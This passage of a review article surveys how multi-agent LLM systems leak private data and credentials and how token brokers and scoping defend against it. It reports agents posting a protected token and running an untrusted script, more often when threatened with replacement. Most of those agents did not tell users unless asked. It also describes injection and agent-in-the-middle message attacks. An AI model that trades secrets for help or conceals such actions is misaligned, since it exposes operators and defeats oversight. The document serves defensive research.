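The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each with five models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. After discarding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces. Each trace contains the same task done once by a single agent and once by a coordinator with one worker.

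| Where a leak occurred | Single agent | Team of two |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Does not apply | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Does not apply | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The attacks made almost no difference to whether messages between agents contained something they shouldn't. Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs. In a quarter, the attacker could only plant outside content, and the rate was 70.6%. In the other quarter, the attacker had access to part of the system, and the rate was 66.3%.

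The paper also reports a 79.9% attack success rate, but most of that can't be attributed to the attacks, because the rate counts any leak in an attacked run as a success and about seven in ten runs leak without an attack.

*Loose Lips* (2026) criticises AgentLeak and similar benchmarks for treating privacy as a matter of what an adversary can extract, when the more ordinary problem is cooperating agents that leak by accident. This fairly describes how the AgentLeak paper frames its results, but its runs without an attack are still evidence about accidental leaks, and arguably the most useful evidence in the paper.

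In a smaller set of tests without an attacker, using four agent frameworks, messages between agents leaked only 28 to 35% of the time, compared with 69.3% in the paper's other unattacked runs. The paper attributes the gap to attacks raising the rate to 68.8%, but attacks can't explain a difference between two sets of unattacked runs. The smaller tests probably used different tasks or recorded messages differently. Either way, the rate for ordinary cooperation could be about a third or two thirds depending on the set-up, so the exact number is a poor basis for planning.

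The rise from 43.2% with a single agent to 68.9% with multiple agents comes partly from counting more channels. A single agent sends no messages to other agents, so the benchmark can only measure leaks in its final output, even though its context window held the entire vault. The drop in final-output leaks, from 43.2% to 27.2%, compares the same channel in both setups, but El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator also received a more structured task. A single agent with the same instructions might have leaked as little.

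The paper's headline claim is that auditing only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces, an internal channel leaked while the final output was clean. Leaks occurred somewhere in 68.9% of traces and in the final output in 27.2%, so an output audit would miss about 61% of the traces that leaked, which is worse than the paper claims.

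The gap was widest in healthcare, where 62.4% of traces had a clean output and an internal leak, compared with 24.6% in corporate work. Models differed even more. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, messages between agents leaked in 28.1% of traces and final outputs in 3.3%. With Mistral Large, the figures were 96.2% and 47.5%. All five models leaked more in messages between agents than in final outputs, which supports the paper's view that the design of the team is at fault. But the rate of leaks between agents varied by 68 points across models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of model is secondary.

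In smaller samples of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of cases, and leaks through the logs were even more common. The leaks to tools may be more serious because a tool can belong to another company, in which case the clinic's objection no longer applies.

On test passages, the detector missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean text. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds. That is plausible for messages between agents, since most of them contained leaks. Most final outputs were clean, so if the same error rates applied, false alarms would outnumber missed leaks, and the 27.2% leak rate for final outputs would be slightly too high.

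### Who receives the secret in a larger team

AgentLeak uses only two agents, so it can't show where a secret goes after the first handover. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in each of six topologies. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, and one framework, LangGraph, and tracked one secret per scenario. Unlike AgentLeak, they tested whether the secret reached an agent that had no right to it.

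The original two agents kept their rights, but the added agents had none, so any secret that reached an added agent counted as an unauthorised disclosure. The table shows how often this happened without an attacker.

| Agents | Who can message whom | Secret reached an added agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | Coordinator and worker | 0%, since there are no added agents |
| 7 | One coordinator with six workers | 35.3% |
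| 4 | Everyone can message everyone | 45.6% |
| 7 | Everyone can message everyone | 44.1% |
| 10 | Everyone can message everyone | 44.7% |
| 7 | A head, two deputies and four workers | 49.9% |

The highest rate in any condition was 52.2%, in the hierarchy with an attacker inside the system. The share of scenarios with a leak in at least one channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all topologies and levels of attack. Larger teams did not disclose secrets in more scenarios, but they had more channels through which to disclose them. Once a system had more than one agent, the number of agents mattered little, as the teams of 4, 7 and 10 show.

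These percentages depend on the rule that added agents have no right to see any of the information. A real company would add an agent for a purpose and normally let it see something, so some of these disclosures would be legitimate. The experiment shows that operators need to decide what an added agent may know, because in a third to a half of these scenarios the added agent learned information it had no right to see.

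Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the secret reached some unauthorised recipient, old or new, in 84 to 86% of scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with their finding of a leak in some channel in only about 62% of scenarios, because every case in which the secret reaches an unauthorised recipient ought to count as such a leak. The two measures must detect the secret differently, so it is safer to compare topologies within one measure than to compare the measures with each other.

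The rates depended more on the model than on the topology. In the five larger teams, the secret reached an added agent in 57 to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 21 to 24% with Llama 3.3 70B, and 9 to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The hierarchy was the worst topology for Qwen3-32B but not for the other three models.

The framework also mattered. When the researchers repeated the test in AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate fell from 49.9% to 24.7%. In AutoGen, the secret reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs where at least one added agent was one message away from the first agent that held it, but in only 2.8% of runs where every added agent was at least two messages away. In LangGraph, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection.

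The likely reason is that AutoGen's agents pass information by writing messages, so a secret travels down the chain only if each agent repeats it, whereas LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, but it fits the results for injected instructions, which weakened as agents reworded them in direct messages but survived intact when software copied them.

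*Topology Matters* (2025) reaches a partly different ranking, and no arrangement in these experiments was safest for every purpose. With four agents running Llama-3.1-70B, a team whose members could all message each other leaked 29.65% of the time, and a tree leaked 17.47%. A tree is a hierarchy, which was the leakiest arrangement in the LangGraph test. But the studies test different things. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, an attacker in *Topology Matters* repeatedly questions agents to extract their memories, and a tree puts more agents between that attacker and the secret. In ordinary cooperation, the same tree may expose the secret to more agents because work has to pass through its middle layer.

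### A 150-fold difference between frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the 485 scenarios in eight frameworks, using the same model, prompts, tools and permissions but letting each framework coordinate the agents in its own way. The rates from this test appear to be shares of individual channel events, such as one message or one tool call, so they are not comparable with the shares of scenarios above.

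AutoGen had the highest leak rate, at 43.4%. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI had rates between 21.0% and 25.5%. The other four (Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK) all stayed below 0.7%, with Google's the lowest at 0.29%.

That ratio is imprecise because its denominator is so small that slight changes in it shift the result a lot. When the researchers repeated the runs with more randomness in the model's output, Google's rate rose to as much as 0.40% and the ratio fell to about 108. They treat the bottom four frameworks as tied. The gap between the two groups was stable at about 20 percentage points in every repetition, and no framework changed groups.

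The experiment doesn't show what the low-leakage frameworks do differently. The researchers measured leaks and the accuracy of the leaked values, but not whether the agents completed their tasks, so a framework could score well because its agents exchange less information or get less done. Where the researchers could check a leaked value, such as a phone number or account number, AutoGen's agents reproduced it correctly 87% of the time and LlamaIndex's only 36%. These errors don't explain the gap between the two groups, which remained when the researchers counted only exact disclosures.

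AutoGen's ranking also depends on the measure. It had the highest share of leaking events, but in the topology tests its secrets reached added agents less often than LangGraph's did. A framework can therefore be better at keeping a secret from other agents even if the agents that already have it repeat it constantly.

### When another agent asks for confirmation

Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations of up to 20 turns to see what prompts a disclosure. They used eight kinds of turn, including handovers, explanations, corrections and small talk. When an agent asked another to confirm, deny or restate a particular value, the reply disclosed the secret 25.9% of the time, compared with between 0.9% and 2.7% for every other kind of turn. These requests for confirmation made up about 8% of the turns but produced about 58% of the disclosures.

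Checking a value before acting on it is good practice, but answering a question like "is this the right account number?" reveals information whether or not the number is right. A yes confirms a guess, and if the number is wrong, a helpful agent may supply the correct one.

The scripts probably made such questions more common than they would be in normal work, so 58% is not an estimate for deployed systems. The difference in rates is more informative. It also suggests that an agent could check whether the asker has a right to a private value before confirming it, as a bank does before discussing an account. The researchers did not test this change.

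About 60% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns. Longer conversations gave agents more chances to repeat a secret, but the researchers found no steady build-up of new disclosures.

### Whether harmless answers add up to a secret

A team of agents might also reveal something that no single agent states. For example, one agent might mention a department and another a date that together identify a person. If this were common, checking messages one at a time would not be enough.

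Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether a secret could be worked out from a single channel that didn't state it, from two such channels together, or from the combined information of two agents when neither had the secret. Across 179,098 tests, a judge model flagged 550 apparent successes. The researchers checked all of them by hand and confirmed none. Most of the flagged pairs of agents showed no trace of the true value, and in 60 of them one agent already had the secret.

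Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, found that harmless answers from several agents can be combined to reveal private information. They gave each agent a harmless table and had an adversary question the agents in turn. In one example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he is probably worried about his heart.

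The researchers built 119 scenarios, each with a sensitive conclusion and a harmless one, both of which required the same kind of combining of information. They instructed the agents to reason step by step before answering.

| Model defending the data | Sensitive conclusion blocked | Harmless conclusion reached |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% |

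For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures add up to 100%, so the adversary reached the sensitive conclusion exactly as often as the harmless one. This suggests that these agents weren't protecting anything and that the "blocked" cases were ordinary failures to finish the task. With GPT-5, the adversary reached the sensitive conclusion less often than the harmless one, but still succeeded about 30% of the time.

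The two studies are compatible because they tested different secrets and different adversaries. Patil and colleagues designed every secret so that the tables would reveal it, and they gave the adversary a correct plan for collecting the pieces. They describe their result as an approximate upper bound. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's study, nobody was trying to combine information, and many of the secrets, such as account numbers, couldn't be inferred from other facts. They also pooled the knowledge of only two agents at a time. Their result of zero suggests that accidental reconstruction is unlikely in tasks like theirs, but it doesn't show that customer tables are safe when an outsider can query the agents that hold them.

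Patil and colleagues had some success with two defences. When each agent considered what the questioner might already know and want, the agents blocked 89 to 97% of sensitive conclusions, but harmless questions succeeded only 53 to 62% of the time. When the agents shared a record of all questions and answers and any agent could veto a reply, they blocked 87 to 90% of sensitive conclusions, and harmless questions succeeded 66 to 70% of the time.

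Both defences require someone to list the dangerous combinations in advance. The shared record also gathers in one place the pieces of information the company had kept apart. The adversary in these tests could only ask questions, so the tests don't show what would happen if an attacker could read the record.

### From personal data to keys and passwords

Nearly all of this evidence is about personal and business information, such as diagnoses, salaries and legal strategies. None of the studies gives a separate leak rate for passwords or access keys, and there are reasons to expect that rate to be different.

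Models seem to be more careful with data that looks like an identifier. In the hierarchical team with Gemini-3.7-Flash, agents forwarded structured values such as social security numbers and account numbers in at most 3.7% of cases, but they forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6%, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%. A key looks much more like an account number than a note, so agents may be more careful with keys too. However, these figures come from only one model, which leaked the least of the four that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested.

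A leaked key is also useful only if every character is correct, whereas a paraphrased diagnosis still reveals the illness. Most of the leaks in AgentLeak's breakdown were paraphrases, and a key can't be paraphrased. Agents in LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI reproduced checkable values correctly only about a quarter of the time, so many of the keys they tried to repeat might be useless.

That protection disappears when software does the copying. A forwarded error log like the deployer's, a shared state or a forked conversation reproduces a key exactly, without any model deciding to disclose it. Keys also appear mainly in technical work, where El Yagoubi and colleagues found some sign that models are less cautious. A single leak is enough to compromise a bearer token, so even a rate of 3.7% per task would be far too high for a team that runs hundreds of tasks a day.

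Piecing a secret together from clues is less of a risk for keys. A well-made key is random, so facts about a company can't be combined to reveal it unless they include parts of the key.

The clinic's objection is also weakest for keys. An agent handling insurance may need part of a patient's file, and people can disagree about which part, but an agent rarely needs to read a key because the surrounding software can attach it to requests. In AgentLeak's terms, the allowed set for most agents should contain no keys, and a key in a message is a fault even if every agent in the team is trustworthy.

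## How credentials are exposed, stolen and delegated

Unlike a misdirected diagnosis, which reveals a fact about a patient, a deployment key that reaches the wrong agent gives that agent the ability to release software. Anyone who later copies the key from the agent's messages, memory or logs gains the same ability.

### What a leaked key allows

Many of the keys that agents use are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A stranger who has copied the deployer's key can therefore connect to the live server from their own computer, without going through the deployer or any other agent. None of the team's filters, permission prompts or refusals apply there, and the server will record whatever the stranger releases as an ordinary release by the deployer.

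A stolen key still works after the conversation has ended and the agents have shut down, until it expires or its owner revokes it, whereas an injected instruction has no effect unless it is in some agent's context window.

A leaked key is in one respect easier to deal with than a leaked diagnosis, because the owner can cancel and replace it. Cancelling it disables every copy at once, including copies nobody knows about. But the owner first has to learn of the leak, which may go unnoticed because copying a key leaves the original unchanged.

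### From a configuration file to the rest of the team

Suppose the owner of the four-agent team keeps the deployment key in a configuration file, where the deployment program can read it. The program needs the key, but the deployer's model doesn't. One day a release fails:

1. The orchestrator asks the deployer to find out why. The deployer opens the configuration file to check the server's address, and the framework adds the whole file, including the key, to the deployer's context window.
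2. At each further step, the framework sends the whole window to the model again. If another company runs the model, the key reaches that company's servers. The framework also writes the exchange to a session log.
3. The deployer reports that the address looks wrong and pastes in the settings as evidence, which puts the key in the orchestrator's context window.
4. The orchestrator passes the settings to the coder, which saves them in a test file in the code repository.
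5. The orchestrator stores a note about the failure in the team's shared memory, with the settings attached.

| Copy of the key | What removes it |
| :- | :- |
| Context windows of three agents | The end of each session |
| Session logs | Someone deletes them, or the software does after a set period |
| Test file in the repository | Someone rewrites the repository's history, because deleting the file leaves its old versions |
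| Shared memory | Someone finds the note and deletes it |

This example involves no attacker, but the team maintains public software, so the test file may have made the key public. The owner should replace the key before removing the copies, because a search could miss one and leave a working key exposed.

A subagent can also use a key that never appears as text. For example, OpenClaw merged a parent agent's stored logins into a subagent's own.

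### Agents that trade a secret for help

The agents in this example expose the key by accident. In November 2026, news outlets reported that AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI safety, had tested whether agents would hand over a secret they had been ordered to keep. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, AE Studio gave coding agents a faulty pricing service to repair and a secret token that they were explicitly told not to share. The agents could also visit a forum where a swarm of 24 other agents had the solution. To get it, an agent had to post its token and run an installation script from the forum.

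| What the agent did | Swarm's forum (181 trials) | Ordinary help forum |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Posted the token | 15% | 2% |
| Ran the script | 24% | 0% |

These percentages correspond to about 27 and 43 of the 181 trials. The press accounts don't give the number of trials on the ordinary forum, but a rate that rounds to 2% requires at least about 40. With that many trials of the same mix of models, chance would be unlikely to explain either difference.

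The cause of the difference is less clear. The swarm demanded the token and the script, and the accounts don't mention a similar demand on the ordinary forum. If there was none, the comparison mainly shows that agents sometimes give up a secret when someone asks for it in exchange for help. To find out whether the number of agents mattered, AE Studio would need to test a single stranger making the same demand.

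Pressure to succeed seems to have made the agents less careful. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a secondary account, lists the nine models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, so its true compliance rate is unlikely to be much above 6% but may not be zero. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

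TechRadar presents this as a difference between cheap and expensive models. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, also blames open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their safeguards work differently. The test covered so few models, with no published rate for most of them, that it can't show whether the difference comes from price, open weights or how each developer trained its model.

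In another 49 runs, the researchers didn't mention the forum. According to HeadTopics, agents still opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%. Three posted the token and five ran the script. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent will visit only the sites its task mentions.

Few agents reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token, only 8 told the user without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told the user unasked and 109 admitted it when asked. Both totals are too large for the 181 main trials alone, so they must include other runs. In a team, an orchestrator that reads only the coder's final report would usually not find out that the key needs replacing. Asking every agent directly whether it has shared a credential would be an easy precaution, although an injected instruction could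 also tell an agent to deny it.

AE Studio based the test on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TechRadar, OpenAI agents built unauthorised forums, stole credentials and broke into the company. The pricing-service test was much simpler because the agents already had the token and only had to keep it.

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) also found that agents violated privacy more in longer social interactions than in single exchanges. They simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents. The simulation imitated Moltbook, a real network that had a large leak.

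### Two different leaks at Moltbook

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that in early 2026 Moltbook's web page contained a key to the site's database. The database service intends that key to be public, provided the site's developer also sets rules on which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

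The database held an authentication token for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Moltbook had issued and stored the tokens and left the database open, so even an agent that never shared a secret would have had its token exposed.

The database also held 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. A user or agent had put these keys in messages, and the database fault then made them public. Wiz doesn't say how many keys there were, and its account of who sent them is inconsistent. One passage says agents shared keys with each other, and another says users shared them because they assumed the messages were private.

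Both may be true, because Moltbook had no way to distinguish an agent from a person running a script. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026), described the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The case shows that working keys turn up in private messages on a network built for agents, but not that any agent chose to send one, so it is weaker evidence about agents' behaviour than AE Studio's test.

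The two kinds of credential also needed different remedies. Moltbook closed the security holes in stages, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. It could also replace its own tokens, but only the owners of the OpenAI keys could cancel those keys, and they had to learn of the leak first.

After Moltbook blocked outsiders from reading the private tables, outsiders could still edit public posts, and Wiz changed one to prove it. According to Wiz, an attacker could have injected instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read, or used a stolen token to send instructions under the name of a well-known agent. Wiz gives no evidence that anyone did either.

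### Keeping the key away from the model

De Lucena advises assuming that outsiders can get at anything a model can access. An agent can still use a key it can't read if a key intermediary, a program between the agent and the outside service, adds the key to the agent's requests.

An agent can use a key without seeing it if an intermediary adds the key to its requests. The agent sends a request with a placeholder where the key should be. The intermediary checks that the request is going to an approved address, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. Willison (2026) describes a sandbox with this kind of mechanism that programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex can use to run code. The sandbox can limit requests to a list of permitted addresses and replace credentials without showing them to the agent.

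Without the address check, if an injected instruction made the agent send a request containing the placeholder to the attacker's server, the intermediary would fill in the key. The intermediary should also remove the key from the service's replies, since an error message may repeat part of the request.

If the four-agent team used an intermediary, the configuration file would contain only a placeholder, and the copies in the logs, the repository and the shared memory would be harmless. The agents in AE Studio's test would have had nothing useful to post. But an intermediary wouldn't have stopped them from running the swarm's script, and a script running in the agent's sandbox may be able to send its own requests through the intermediary. The attacker could then use the key without seeing it.

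### Tokens that expire, narrow and belong to one holder

An intermediary lets an agent do everything the key allows, so the extent of the key's permissions also matters. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, lets a user give a program limited rights without sharing a password. The program receives a token from a token service and sends it to the server it needs to use.

The simplest protection is an expiry time. If the deployer's token lasts five minutes, the copy in last week's session log is useless. But very short lifetimes can interrupt long tasks.

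Another protection ties the token to its holder. The token contains a fingerprint of a cryptographic key held by the deployer's software, which must prove on each connection or request that it has the key. A thief who copies only the token can't provide this proof. This protection depends on keeping the key out of the context window too. It also doesn't stop the deployer from using the token to follow an injected instruction, because the deployer is the rightful holder.

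When one agent delegates to another, the second needs a token too. Under the OAuth Token Exchange standard, the orchestrator presents its own token to the token service and receives a new one for the coder. The new token can record that the coder is acting for the orchestrator, which is acting for the owner. That record shows who delegated the authority, but not that the task was suggested in a stranger's bug report.

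Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the rights passed along it. A client can ask for a token with fewer rights, but the standard doesn't require the token service to calculate a smaller set of rights at each hop. A team could follow the standard and still pass the owner's full access from agent to agent.

Attenuation, the narrowing of a credential's rights each time an agent delegates it, can also happen without contacting the token service. Macaroons, a type of token, make this possible with a keyed hash function, H, which turns a key and a piece of text into a short code that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. The issuer has a secret key k and gives the token an identifier, id. It then computes

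s₀ = H(k, id)

and gives id and s₀ to the orchestrator. To limit the token to the login code, the orchestrator adds that restriction, c₁, and computes

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).

It gives id, c₁ and s₁ to the coder, but keeps s₀. The coder could add a one-hour time limit, c₂, for its own helper by computing s₂ = H(s₁, c₂). A server that knows k can repeat the calculation and check that it produces the same final code. The helper can't remove the time limit, because it would need s₁, which it can't get from s₂.

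This makes it impossible to widen a token but doesn't force anyone to narrow it. A hijacked orchestrator could give the coder id and s₀, which is the unrestricted token, and the issuer wouldn't know. Narrowing can protect against a hijacked agent only if software outside the model does it.

### The four-agent team, hop by hop

Muruaga's proposal, the Agentic Principal Chain, does this calculation outside the model. It describes a scope as four sets: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions that must not both occur in one session (X). When an agent delegates, the software combines the parent's scope with the scope that the operator has set for the recipient's role:

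S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes (∩), but all the prohibitions that appear in either (∪).

Suppose the owner asks the team to fix a crash on the login page and release the repair. The owner's grant covers reading bug reports, editing code, running tests and releasing a version. The coder's role allows it to edit code, run tests and install new packages. The coder can do only what is in the overlap, which is editing code and running tests. It can't install packages because the owner's grant doesn't include that, and it can't release a version because its role doesn't. The same calculation for resources limits it to the login code, even though its role covers the whole repository.

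A token for each agent might then look like this, with lifetimes chosen for illustration:

| Recipient | What the token permits | Where it works | Lifetime |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Orchestrator | Requesting the three tokens below | Token service | 4 hours |
| Reader | Reading reports about the login page | Bug tracker | 10 minutes |
| Coder | Editing the login code and running its tests | Code repository | 1 hour |
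| Deployer | Releasing one named build | Live server | 5 minutes |

Like Cai and colleagues' registry, Muruaga's formula lets a parent grant only permissions it has, so the orchestrator's scope has to include releasing software. But the orchestrator's token works only at the token service, so it can pass on that permission but can't use it.

If the stranger's command now runs in the coder's shell and tries to contact the live server, the server refuses the coder's token. If the command sends that token to the stranger, they have at most an hour to edit the login code with it, and they can't use it at all if the token service has tied it to the coder's software. These limits apply only to services that check tokens, so the command can still read or delete anything on the coder's own machine unless a sandbox prevents it.

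### Tests of a token broker

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose judging such systems by assuming that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, then asking whether the agent can exceed the authority it was delegated. By this standard, telling the model to ask before deleting files is no protection. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access.

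Researchers examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules of MCP. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools and credentials. None is presented as an access-control system, so developers have to add these limits themselves, and the finding is little evidence of how well deployed agent teams are protected.

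MCP did better. Its July 2026 rules tie each token to one server, so a token for the bug tracker wouldn't work on the live server, and tokens can expire quickly. But MCP doesn't narrow rights at each hop between agents or record which agents delegated to which. Dantuluri and Sundi contradict themselves on whether MCP helps with revocation, crediting it with partial support in their comparison of frameworks and none in their comparison of standards.

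Dantuluri and Sundi found the same gap in the wider set of standards. One standard records delegation, another lets holders narrow tokens, and others tie tokens to holders or replace keys automatically. In their account, no standard profile combines these so that each hop produces a narrower, short-lived token that belongs to the receiving agent, and software outside the model checks that token.

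To show that the pieces can work together, they wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a new token at each delegation and checks every tool call. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent with a broad bearer token could carry out all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment, while one with a token from the broker could carry out an average of 1.5.

Those two numbers follow almost entirely from the set-up. The researchers gave one subagent a token that covered everything and the other a token that covered only its task, and the tasks needed about 1.5 actions on average. The experiment confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but it doesn't test the harder part, working out those limits for a real task before the agent starts. If the limits are too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and if an operator widens them to prevent this, the advantage shrinks.

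The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Any sound signature scheme should reject random or altered tokens, so the second result mainly rules out careless programming errors. In another test, an attacker who could present the victim's software identity successfully used a stolen token, so tying a token to its holder is only as reliable as the system that identifies the holder.

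Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A real service would add network delays, but even several milliseconds would be short compared with the time a model takes to respond. The researchers haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat these tests directly.

### Tests of combined actions

Some permissions, such as reading confidential documents and sending email, are harmless separately but can be harmful together. The Agentic Principal Chain keeps a record of the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair. The record covers every agent in the chain, so this check can in principle detect when one agent reads a document and another sends it out.

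This works only if someone has listed every dangerous combination in advance and the software handles requests one at a time. If two agents sent requests at the same moment, the software might approve both before recording either.

The system also sets a session budget that limits, for example, the number of delegations and irreversible actions. With a limit of one irreversible action, the deployer could release the repair once, and the software would refuse a second release. Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's reach can't grow as authority passes down the chain, because each hop keeps only the overlap of two scopes, budget limits can only fall, and whatever a parent has already used counts against its subagent's limits. The proof assumes that the software doing these calculations is secure.

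Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 cases, many of them from the public benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results would not depend on how well a model resists injection. In AgentDojo, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent.

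Prohibited pairs of actions are well suited to stopping data theft, which usually involves reading something and then sending it. Attacks that destroy or alter data may need only one action, so the system also refuses actions that don't fit a task statement prepared by the user's side before the session. This check reduced the success rate of destruction attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

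Across 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and an injection, the protection lowered agents' performance on their legitimate work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, since a lot of ordinary office work consists of reading a document and emailing someone about it.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent test single agents, so most of this evidence concerns what one agent may do with its own tools. Muruaga tested delegation separately in 99 scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops. The system assumes that an attacker can't carry influence from one session to the next, but AgentWorm did so by saving its instructions in the agent's configuration files. An infected agent could read a secret in one session and send it out in another, and neither session's record would contain the prohibited pair of actions.

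### Misuse within a narrow scope

Suppose the stranger's bug report leads the coder to weaken the password check while repairing the login page. The coder's token permits it to edit the login code. The tests pass because none of them covers the change. The orchestrator requests a token for the new build, and the deployer releases the build to the live server. Every token in this chain is valid, narrowly scoped and held by the right agent, and the delegation record correctly traces back to the owner.

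Prohibiting pairs of actions doesn't help here either, because the harmful pair, editing the code and then releasing it, is also what the owner asked for. Limiting the deployer to one named build prevents it from releasing a different one, but the named build already contains the stranger's change.

Muruaga says this problem is outside the system's aims, because the system is meant to limit the authority an agent can use, not to judge whether a permitted action is the right one. Dantuluri and Sundi are less clear about this. They report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it checks only signatures, revocations, holders and restrictions, which don't show whose purpose an action serves. The broker can therefore block such an attack only when the attack requires an action outside the token's scope.

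The owner could require a person's approval before the token service issues the deployer's token. That person would need to see the code change itself, because the same bug report may have influenced the orchestrator's summary.

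## Tampering with message buses and agent protocols

Even if every agent in a team ignores injected instructions and holds only the tokens it needs, someone who can change the messages between them can still do harm. Suppose the coder tests build 41 and reports that it fails the login test, but the software carrying the report changes "fails" to "passes". The orchestrator then requests a token for build 41, and the deployer uses it as intended, releasing a build with a broken login page to the live server.

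### Attacks on a message bus

Suppose the four agents exchange messages through a bus that another company runs. The operator of the bus, or an intruder who has broken into it, can attack messages in four main ways:

- Interception means reading a message meant for someone else, such as an error log that contains the deployment key.
- Alteration means changing a message on its way, as with the test report.
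- Forgery means writing a new message under an agent's name, such as an order from the orchestrator to the coder.
- Replay means sending a genuine message again later. Yesterday's report that the tests passed is the coder's own, word for word, but it is misleading if today's tests have failed.

An intruder can also delay or withhold a message, so that a warning arrives after the release.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used by secure websites, gives partial protection because it covers only the connection between two computers. The coder's computer encrypts the report for the bus, which decrypts it, works out who should receive it and encrypts it again for the orchestrator. Someone tapping the network sees scrambled text, but the bus can read the message and change it before re-encrypting it. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that message brokers and gateways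 do this legitimately, so TLS can't protect a team from such an intermediary.

The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists insecure communication between agents as one of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, under the code ASI07. Its announcement describes the category in one line, as forged messages between agents that misdirected entire clusters. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes the risk to messages that lack authentication or protection. Palo Alto Networks' broader summary includes replay, tampering and failure to check what a message means. OWASP presents the risks on its list as having already occurred. It names an incident for some of them, such as memory poisoning, but not for ASI07.

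### Altered messages and the shape of the team

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called agent-in-the-middle. The attacker can intercept and change messages sent to one agent, the victim, but can't tamper with any other part of the team. The attacker knows the team's task but not its topology or its models. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, evaluates how well its previous attempt worked and writes a new instruction for the victim. The victim's reply then goes to the other agents as usual.

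The researchers built teams in AutoGen and in Camel, another open-source framework, with GPT-4o as the default model. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to shift the team's answer by four letters, so that B became F. On programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that scans the names of users' files. In separate tests, the attacker tried to make the team refuse to help.

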